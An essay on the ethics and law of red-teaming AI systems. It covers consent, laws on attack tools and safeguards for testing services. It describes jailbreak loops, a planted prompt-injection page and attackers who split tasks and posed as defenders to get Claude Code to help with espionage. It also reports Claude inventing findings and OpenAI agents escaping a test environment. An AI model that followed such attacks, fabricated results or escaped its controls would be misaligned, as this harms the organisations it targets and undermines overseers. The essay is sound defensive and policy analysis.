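Researchers rarely need to expose strangers to the actions of an agent they are testing. If a test might make a shop's agent cancel an order or email a supplier, the researcher can usually place the order from a second account or supply their own email address.

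A test also burdens the staff who maintain a shared service, because they have to investigate alarms without knowing that the attacker is a researcher. Hantke, Roth and colleagues interviewed 23 lawyers, ethics reviewers and operators, and surveyed another 119 operators. In the survey, 57% of operators viewed academic scans positively. That figure may be too high, because those who replied may have been unusually sympathetic. About 41,000 invitations were delivered, but people opened the survey only 291 times. The operators who approve of scans also can't consent on behalf of those who don't.

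### The Minnesota patches

The best-known dispute over testing without consent in computer security concerned people reviewing code. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip a security flaw into Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, by disguising it as a repair. Developers called maintainers review each proposed change, or patch. Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, describe the procedure:

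1. They used software to find three places where Linux was one condition short of a security flaw, and three real minor bugs whose repair could supply that condition.
2. For each bug, they wrote a small patch that introduced the missing condition, and a second patch that repaired the bug properly.
3. They emailed the flawed patches to the Linux community without revealing who they were.
4. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to use the patch, and sent the proper one.

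None of the flawed patches that Wu and Lu sent to the maintainers entered Linux. Wu and Lu kept each patch under five lines to save the maintainers' time, but admitted that they still wasted some of it. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would have been watching for flawed patches.

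That was a difficulty, but penetration testers solved it long ago by getting permission from senior managers and not telling the security staff. Wu and Lu could have tried something similar with the project's leaders. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted their paper, later suggested a controlled experiment on a simulated project as an alternative.

The conference's review had failed at several points. According to the IEEE S&P statement (2021), four reviewers placed the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. When the paper's abstract drew protests on Twitter in November 2020, the chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research. The paper stayed in the program. The committee later concluded that the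 board had received too little detail and that researchers should consult a board before an experiment.

The dispute revived in April 2021, when the same group sent in patches from another project. A senior Linux developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned the whole university from contributing. The conference committee reviewed the study again and found that it had violated the autonomy of people it affected and had not minimized harm. The committee also found that the maintainers had rejected all three flawed patches, though not necessarily because of the flaws, and that the experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. The researchers had therefore used the maintainers' time without learning much. On April 26, before the committee could vote on a retraction, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, citing the lack of appropriate consent and approval.

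Most of the harm came from lost trust. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that Linux developers re-reviewed 435 earlier contributions connected with the university. They judged 349 correct and found 39 that still needed fixing. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 developers took part in the review. The study itself had involved four patches, one of them valid, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

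Some LWN readers thought the outrage excessive. One pointed out that companies send their employees fake phishing emails without asking each of them. Another replied that someone senior approves those exercises, and that employees accept such monitoring as a condition of using the company's systems. The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* now similarly treat developers as having agreed to receive patches sent in good faith but not deliberately flawed ones, and require explicit agreement from developers for research on them.

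A prompt that only a language model reads wastes nobody's time. An AI test starts to resemble the Minnesota study, which involved human maintainers, when employees have to investigate the test or an agent passes a false message on to a person.

Conferences have since tightened their rules. The IEEE symposium announced an ethics committee that can reject a paper whatever its technical merit, even if a university board has approved the work. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) notes that every submission to USENIX's 2026 security conference must include an ethical analysis based on the people affected. But a conference sees a study only after the researchers have carried it out. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, describes this as a recurring concern. University boards can act earlier, but *Navigating the Ethics of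 Internet Measurement* (2025) found that they often lack the technical knowledge to judge such work. Hantke, Roth and colleagues propose that researchers register a scan in advance with a trusted third party. Such a body could also review AI tests and help researchers who don't belong to a university.

### What automation changes

The ACLU argues that most automated research only does what a person could do by hand. That describes collecting public web pages well, but it is less convincing for attacks, where the risk grows with the number of prompts. Suppose each prompt independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing another customer's data. Someone who types ten prompts has about a 0.01% chance of exposing anything. An automated loop that sends 115,200 prompts over a weekend has about a 68% chance. A tester can therefore expect the whole test to harm someone even though each prompt is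 almost certainly harmless.

The target's owner pays the employees who investigate the testing and, if the chatbot is free, the computing costs too. USENIX asks researchers who test live services, including ones that give access to non-public models, to scale down their experiments and to consider processing costs, human effort and the effects on other users.

Automation also removes the pause in which a person can prevent harm. Wu and Lu could withdraw each flawed patch because they were exchanging emails with the people reviewing it. An agent can find a password and use it within seconds, so a researcher who only reads the logs days later has not supervised it. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents' activity to Hugging Face.

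Finally, other people can easily repeat an automated test. Ten research groups that run the same test impose roughly ten times the burden of one, but the later groups learn less because the first has already published. USENIX warns that earlier experiments do not automatically justify similar ones. People who copy the software may leave out the original researcher's precautions, which is one reason to decide separately whether to release it.

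### Conditions for testing without consent

Testing without the owner's consent is most defensible when it meets these conditions:

1. The result matters to people who cannot get it for themselves.
2. The owner has refused or ignored a request, or asking would spoil the result, and no local copy, simulation or access program can answer the question.
3. The test avoids everyone else's data, money and messages.
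4. It deceives no one and gives people no significant work that they have not agreed to do.
5. It is no larger than the question requires, and a person approves any action outside the tester's own accounts.
6. Someone independent has reviewed the plan beforehand, and the tester reports the findings and takes responsibility for any damage.

*The Menlo Report* lets researchers weigh risks to individuals against benefits to society. Someone testing without permission should follow a stricter rule and treat other people's data as off limits, however valuable the result, because researchers tend to overrate the importance of their own work.

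### The jailbreak loop

There is a good case that running the jailbreak loop serves the public interest if millions of people use the chatbot. Testing a downloaded model is not a substitute, because the public chatbot has its own filters and instructions. The researcher should still ask the developer for permission first. If the developer might tighten its safeguards during the test, the researcher can leave the dates and the account out of the request.

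If the developer refuses permission, a researcher who continues testing breaks a promise, because they accepted terms that forbid jailbreaking. The researcher has some obligation to keep that promise even though they had no chance to negotiate it, and USENIX expects authors to justify breaking terms of service. Breaking a term that prevents outsiders from measuring a widely used product's safety is easier to justify than exceeding a request limit that keeps the service working for others. The researcher should therefore stay within the request limit.

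The loop also sends more prompts than it needs to. About 1,070 independent attempts drawn from a fixed set of prompts are enough to estimate a failure rate to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. Sending 115,200 would narrow the margin to about 0.3 points, which would rarely change anyone's view of the chatbot. The researcher can develop the attacks on a downloaded model, since some attacks work on several models, and send only the final set to the live one. At 10 prompts a minute, 1,070 attempts take less than two hours, so a person can watch the whole run. The judge can record whether each answer was dangerous and then delete the text, so the test does not leave behind a collection of weapon-making instructions.

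With those changes and an independent review, the researcher can defend the test even if the developer has refused permission. The original plan, to send thousands of prompts over a weekend without supervision, is much harder to defend.

### The planted page

The planted page is harder to justify than a small jailbreak test because the researcher cannot ask the agents' users for consent.

Keeping the instruction trivial reduces the risk, but even a visit to a second address can be dangerous. Hantke, Roth and colleagues recall Encore, a study of internet censorship that could make the browsers of people living under repressive governments request banned websites. A university board had approved the study. The second address should therefore be on the researcher's own harmless site, where a short notice can explain the study and give a contact. The researcher should count visitors without storing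 their IP addresses.

The larger problem is that a live test may be unnecessary. Without involving any strangers, the researcher could subscribe to the leading agents, send them to the page from test accounts, and measure how often each one obeys hidden instructions. Only a live page can show how agents behave with the settings and permissions that people give them. A researcher who needs to know that could defend a few days of live testing, once tests on the researcher's own accounts have shown that the instruction does nothing unexpected.

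## Keeping attack tools out of the wrong hands

Red-teaming software is dual-use, meaning that it serves defenders and attackers equally well. A researcher checking whether their own chatbot leaks data can run the same generator and judge as a thief trying to steal someone else's customer records. The user types in the target's address, and the program does not record whether the target's owner agreed to the test.

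Two German groups made this point to their country's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) when it considered a law against hacking tools. According to *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, argued that a program's purpose always depends on the situation in which someone uses it. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, a society of computer scientists, added that defenders need real attack programs to check their own security.

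Code can contain clues to its purpose. A program with one bank's address built into it is hard to explain as a general testing tool. But most clues are weak, because red teams imitate criminals, including how criminals avoid detection. Lawmakers have therefore looked mainly at what the maker intended and who would receive the tool.

### Britain's offence of supplying tools

In Britain, making or supplying a tool can be a crime even if nobody ever uses it. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act carries up to two years in prison, and the state of mind it requires depends on what the person did:

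- Making, adapting, supplying or offering an article is an offence if the person intends it for use in committing or assisting a computer-misuse offence.
- Supplying or offering an article is also an offence if the person believes that such use is likely.
- Obtaining an article is an offence if the person intends to use it in this way or to pass it on for such use.

Parliament created the section in 2006. At first, it covered people who obtained a tool only if they meant to supply it to others. The *Serious Crime Act 2015* extended it to people who obtain a tool to commit an offence themselves. An "article" includes any program or electronic data, so a spreadsheet of working prompt injections could count, as could the software that wrote them.

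The rule on belief worries researchers most because it applies even to people who intend no harm. However, *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, says that possessing a tool is not an offence in itself and that a supplier who merely suspects misuse does not have the required belief. To decide whether misuse was likely, prosecutors consider what the tool does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. The guidance contrasts sending a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly.

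Prosecutors also ask whether the maker developed the tool solely to commit an offence, whether legitimate dealers sell it widely, and whether it has many lawful users. These questions favor established commercial products. A new attack generator from a university has no sales and no lawful users beyond its developers, although they can show that they did not build it solely for crime.

If the university puts its generator online and 10,000 people download it, the researchers should expect somebody to misuse it. If that expectation were enough to break the law, almost every popular security tool would be illegal to distribute in Britain. The Crown Prosecution Service's questions avoid that result by focusing on the tool's normal use, but they are guidance for prosecutors and don't bind courts. A record of why the researchers published the tool and what they left out of it would be useful evidence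 if anyone challenged them.

### Germany's test of purpose

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, which took effect in August 2007, covers computer programs "whose purpose" is to commit data espionage or interception. When the Constitutional Court considered the law, making, obtaining or distributing such a program to prepare for one of those offences carried up to a year in prison.

Three people challenged it. One managed a penetration-testing company and sometimes collected malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. Another, a professor in Berlin, gave students security tools such as nmap, a widely used program that maps networks, and let anyone download them from his home page. He assumed that a few students misused them and had heard of cases. The third used nmap on his own Linux computer.

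In May 2009 the court refused to hear their complaints because it found that section 202c did not apply to what they had described, so none of them needed protection from it.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that a program falls under section 202c only if someone developed or modified it intending to use it for one of the listed crimes, and if that intention shows outwardly, for example in the program's design or in advertising for illegal use. Being well suited to crime is not enough, so dual-use tools fall outside the offence. The professor was therefore not at risk of prosecution under section 202c, even though he expected some misuse.

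The testing company's malicious programs were harder to defend, since their authors had probably written them for crime. The court cleared the company because it planned to use them only on systems whose owners had consented, and so was not preparing an offence. An authorized tester in Germany may therefore obtain malicious software even from a source whose other customers are probably criminals.

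The second part of the test, preparing an offence, is fairly easy to meet. Most of the legal scholars the court cited thought that a person prepares an offence if they expect someone to use the program for crime and accept that outcome. Someone who passes real malware to an anonymous buyer, expecting it to be used for crime, may meet that standard.

A red-teaming loop marketed to companies for testing their own chatbots should be lawful in Germany, but selling the same code with a promise that it will empty strangers' accounts would be unlawful.

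### American law and export controls

The CFAA has no general offence of making attack tools, but it punishes trafficking in passwords, and a toolmaker who knowingly helps a particular intruder can be guilty of aiding the intrusion. Copyright law goes further, because Section 1201 bans distributing tools designed primarily to break digital locks on copyrighted works. The exemption for security research allows researchers to break a lock but not to distribute a tool for breaking it.

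Export rules govern where a tool can be sent. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added systems for generating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software" to its control list. The term covers software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections, and then takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

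Researchers objected that they might need a license just to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. In 2017 the member countries exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. Disclosure here means reporting a flaw to, or analyzing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. Selling the details to a broker who resells them to spies does not qualify. The exemption covers technical information but not the delivery systems themselves.

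The US Commerce Department issued its version of the controls in 2021. The rule allows many exports without a license, but not if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's authorization. "Reason to know" is a lower standard than the belief that section 3A requires, so an exporter who ignores obvious warning signs risks liability.

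Most jailbreak generators probably fall outside these controls. They produce text that changes a model's answer, whereas the "protective countermeasures" in the definition are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing. An agent that writes attack code and delivers it to another computer could well be covered. Oddly, because published software is generally exempt, a company may need a license to sell a tool privately to one foreign customer but not to publish it for anyone to use.

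### Misuse since 2025

Criminals used professional testing tools such as Cobalt Strike, a well-known commercial product that imitates an intruder inside a network, long before AI agents existed. Its maker, Fortra, reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years, after it worked with Microsoft and others to seize the internet addresses that criminals relied on. The figure is Fortra's own and does not measure how many of those criminals switched to a free alternative.

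Newer tools attract criminals faster. In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use HexStrike AI, an open-source testing framework, within hours of its release. Their messages show interest but don't show that any attack succeeded.

The best-documented case appeared two months later in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic identified the group as sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

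The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. They also divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked ordinary on its own. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration-testing tools and wrote its own code mainly to connect them.

The false story gained the attackers time, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Claude also hampered the attackers by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them, including passwords that did not work. This account comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude and could see only what happened on its own service. Even so, the case shows that a testing service can't accept a customer's description of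 itself as proof.

### Checking the target and the customer

A testing service can start by asking the customer to prove control of the target. It issues a random code, which the customer must place on the target website or in the public records for its domain name, and then looks for the code there. Someone who picks a stranger's website will normally fail this check.

A similar check is possible for cloud accounts. Before approving some customers for reduced safeguards, Anthropic has them run a command in their cloud account to prove that they administer it. Anthropic checks the account they will use to access Claude, but a testing service could use the same technique to check that a customer administers the target's account.

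Someone with enough control of the website to place the code may lack the authority to approve an attack. That person could be a junior employee or an intruder who has taken over the site. The service therefore still needs a signed authorization and the consent of the other parties behind the chatbot. It should repeat the check before every test, since a domain or a chatbot can change owners.

Identity checks make customers easier to trace and make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. They do less against a well-funded attacker, who can set up a real company or take over a verified customer's account. They also don't show what a customer plans to do with the tools.

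These checks turn away honest people too. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still receiving a message that the account was ineligible or the identity could not be verified. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had an undisclosed reason, but the researcher says that support staff could not escalate the complaint. A service that rejects people automatically should have someone who can review those rejections.

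### Limits that the agent cannot change

An allowlist names the only addresses that the software may contact. If the list is just a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent may misread it, decide that it doesn't apply, or follow a hostile instruction from the target instead. The service should therefore send all traffic through a gateway, a separate program that blocks traffic to any address not on the list. The agent must have no password for the gateway and no other route to the internet.

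A gateway reliably stops a direct connection to the wrong computer. It is less useful if a permitted computer can pass requests on, which is how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026. A chatbot under test may also have its own connections to payment or email systems. The gateway would let through a message that persuades the chatbot to send a stranger money, because the chatbot is an approved destination. The best protection is to connect the chatbot to dummy versions of those systems.

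Caps on requests and spending limit how much harm a mistake can do before someone notices. They would also make a large attack somewhat harder. The group that Anthropic caught made thousands of requests at its peak, sustaining several per second. But a single request can still delete a record. A patient attacker can also spread the work over many accounts, so the service should count usage by customer and by target as well as by account. A spending cap limits only what the tester pays, and the target's owner may spend much more on computing and investigation.

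An agent should wait for a person's approval before taking some actions, such as using a password it has found or changing a record. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends that security customers partly automate this step, using a separate review that checks actions that need extra permissions and can block destructive ones before they run. The company still advises adding human oversight for riskier work.

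Human approval fails when people approve everything. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours, and its operator then took two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the attack. That operator wanted the attack to succeed, but a tired employee with forty requests waiting could be just as quick. A service can reduce the number of requests by blocking out-of-scope actions outright, so that people review only the doubtful ones. It should also show the reviewer each action's destination and expected effect in plain words, since the agent's own summary may be wrong.

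The last limit is a stop switch, which should cancel the agent's credentials and cut the gateway's connection. It should also trigger automatically if the gateway loses contact with the people supervising the test. The switch cannot undo actions or recall messages already sent, and someone has to watch the test to know when to press it.

### Logs and notice

A service should keep a tamper-evident log so that it can prove afterwards what its software did. Each entry in such a log contains a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Whoever runs the log could still recalculate every fingerprint from that point on, so the service should regularly send the latest one to the customer or another outsider.

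The log cannot stop an action as it happens, and it won't show an action that the software never recorded. Recording at the gateway is safer than relying on the agent's own notes for this reason. The service should encrypt the log, as testers should encrypt their notes, and mask the passwords in it.

If a test reaches someone outside the scope, the service owes that person a prompt warning. The warning should include the times, the source addresses, what the software did, what data it may have obtained, and a contact who can answer questions. If the service waits until it understands everything, the victim may keep searching for an intruder after the intrusion has ended.

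Notice fails most often because nobody realizes there is anyone to notify. A service can reduce this risk by comparing its traffic with the allowlist every day and, unless the customer wants a covert test, by identifying itself in its requests. It should also set a deadline for notice in advance, such as 24 hours, so that lawyers do not have to agree on one during the incident.

### One test from sign-up to a blocked request

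Suppose the insurer from the vendor scan uses a testing service that sends the attacks from its own servers. The figures are illustrative.

1. The insurer's security manager signs up. The service checks the company's registration and the manager's identity, then phones the insurer's main number to confirm that the manager works there.
2. The manager names the test copy of the chatbot as the target. The service issues a code, and the insurer's technical staff place it on that address.
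3. The manager uploads the signed authorization and the consent of the cloud host and the model's developer. An employee of the service compares them with the target.
4. The service enters one address in the gateway, with caps of 10,000 messages and $500. It requires human approval for any use of a password.
5. The test begins at 10 p.m. At 1:12 a.m., the chatbot reveals an address and a password belonging to the payment firm. The agent proposes to log in there to see whether the password works.
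6. The gateway finds that the address is not on its list and drops the request. It writes a log entry with the password masked and pauses the run.
7. The employee on call confirms that nothing reached the payment firm and phones the insurer, which asks the firm to replace the password. A signatory allows the test to resume in the morning.

The payment firm gets a useful warning without being attacked. The insurer still learns about a serious flaw, because the leaked password is the finding. The insurer would have learned little more from testing whether the password worked, and the test would have required access that nobody had authorized.

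If the agent had asked the chatbot to issue a refund through its own connection to the payment firm, the gateway would have let the message through. The insurer would then have depended on the test copy's dummy payment system.

### Vetted access to the strongest models

A service that uses a commercial model to write attacks also needs one that won't refuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates with the leading models. State laws may slightly increase the pressure on developers to make their models refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with programs that reduce refusals for people they have vetted.

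OpenAI launched its program in February 2026 and now offers it under the name Daybreak. Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program in October. The table gives the main rules.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Confirming flaws, analyzing malware, responding to incidents | Verification; no reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra without Red |
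| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | Separate approval; a further one for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Verification and stronger login security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing and developing attack tools | Proof of a testing record; background checks |
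| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Detailed review with the US government |

The access tier makes a large difference to how many requests for advanced hacking work a model completes. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the external filters had little effect because the model itself still refused. The test measured willingness to answer, so it does not show how many of the refusals would have blocked honest work.

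Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must, among other things, have been registered as a business for at least a year, have two certified testers and provide a redacted example of recent work. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks, but demand has slowed reviews.

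Anthropic also says it may refuse an organization for reasons that include work that is not mainly defensive, a government that could compel the organization to hand over access, and customers who are mostly military, intelligence or police agencies. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

OpenAI relies heavily on contracts. A company joining its program guarantees that its application is accurate, must report changes and may not share its access with outsiders. If the company breaks the rules and someone else claims damages from OpenAI, the company has to pay, without the usual limits on its liability. That gives an established business a strong reason to take care, but it is unlikely to deter a front company with no assets.

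OpenAI allows customers to use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit authorization to test. But both companies rely largely on the customer's word about each target, backed by monitoring. Neither company's approval gives a tester permission to attack someone else's system, so an approved tester who targets the wrong system has the same legal problem as one without approval.

### What the programs mean for AI testers

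The rules fit in-house teams better than commercial testing services. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes "externally offered security services" from ordinary Daybreak use. So even with the insurer's full permission, the firm it hires would have to turn to OpenAI's separate partner program.

Anthropic accepts applications for client work, but each service needs its own approval. The applying firm's staff must operate Claude, and the client may receive only finished results that the staff have reviewed. A self-service website where customers enter an address and press a start button would count as a product. Anthropic accepts applications for products only at the Defense Access level, and only if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. An automated attack service for the public seems to have no route to approval yet.

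Both companies limit independent researchers to the lowest tier. A bounty hunter can get help confirming a flaw, but someone who works alone developing attack tools can't apply for the tier meant for that work.

The programs are also about computer security. Anthropic's approval changes only its cyber safeguards, leaving protections in areas such as biology in place. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to measure how often Claude gives out weapon-making instructions, or someone auditing a chatbot for racial bias.

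### Ways of releasing a tool

Releasing an attack generator as open source lets other researchers check the results and small companies test their products for free. But anyone can delete an allowlist or a cap from the code, and the researcher who released it can't monitor users or cut off their access.

Delaying the release of attack tools or details gives owners time to repair flaws first. In August 2026, OpenAI described in some detail a flaw it had found in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google had already fixed. It gave little more than a count for over 400 flaws it had found in a popular operating system's kernel, because it was still working to get them repaired. Delay works less well for jailbreaks, which developers may never fully fix. It also does little to reduce the risk from a general attack generator, which can find new flaws after the old ones are fixed.

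Vetted access limits the tool to people who have been checked. In Britain, it is also the safer choice under section 3A, because prosecutors treat a closed list of professionals as a sign of care. Its weaknesses are the cost of checking people and the risk that a recipient leaks a copy. A hosted tool is less exposed to leaks than a downloadable file, because its owner can cancel an account but cannot recall a downloaded copy.

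A developer can also keep the tool and release only its results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when users have direct access to a model. Customers of Anthropic's security scanner can have Mythos 5 examine code they own and receive a description of each flaw with a suggested repair, but they cannot ask the model for an attack. A red-teaming service could similarly report that a chatbot leaks customer records in 3% of attempts and explain the repair without releasing the prompts. Customers could not easily repeat the test to check the repair, however, so the service would have to rerun it for them.

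### How open to be

Defenders have a good argument that restrictions burden them more than they burden attackers. The Chaos Computer Club told the German court that criminals would still get attack software from abroad while the law made defensive work harder. The espionage group's reliance on open-source tools fits that prediction, since taking one more scanner off the internet would hardly have slowed it. There are also more defenders than any company can vet, and a hospital's lone security engineer is less likely to pass a demanding application than a large consultancy is.

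Those who favor restriction can point to the same case. The tools were old, but an AI model that could run them for hours with little supervision was new, and Anthropic expects less experienced groups to be able to attack on this scale now. Because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, the company could detect the group and close its accounts. It could have done neither if the attackers had been running an equally capable model they had downloaded.

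Restriction can also be temporary. In April 2026, only about 40 organizations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By October, individuals with a verified identity could apply for a tier that included newer Mythos models, with safeguards suited to defensive work. The delay gave the first organizations time to find and fix flaws in important software, but everyone else had to wait for access, and the companies chose who went first. OpenAI opened its own program more widely at the time, arguing in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should be broad but increase with trust and safeguards.

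How widely a developer should release an attack tool depends on how much it would add to what attackers already have. A program that sends prompts, counts failures and enforces a scope adds very little, and keeping it secret mostly hurts honest testers. The same is true of attacks that no longer work on any current system. A trained generator that reliably breaks live agents adds more, because it replaces skill that most criminals lack. Its developer should keep it on a hosted service, give vetted testers access and report the weaknesses it finds to every affected company. Dziemian and colleagues made a similar division when they published only part of their attack collection.

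Whoever vets the testers should make it possible for people without an employer to qualify. An individual could start with a low request cap and one target they have proved they control, then earn more access through a record of careful tests. Approval would then depend more on conduct than on the size of the applicant's company, and a dishonest applicant would have to behave well for months before getting access to anything especially dangerous.
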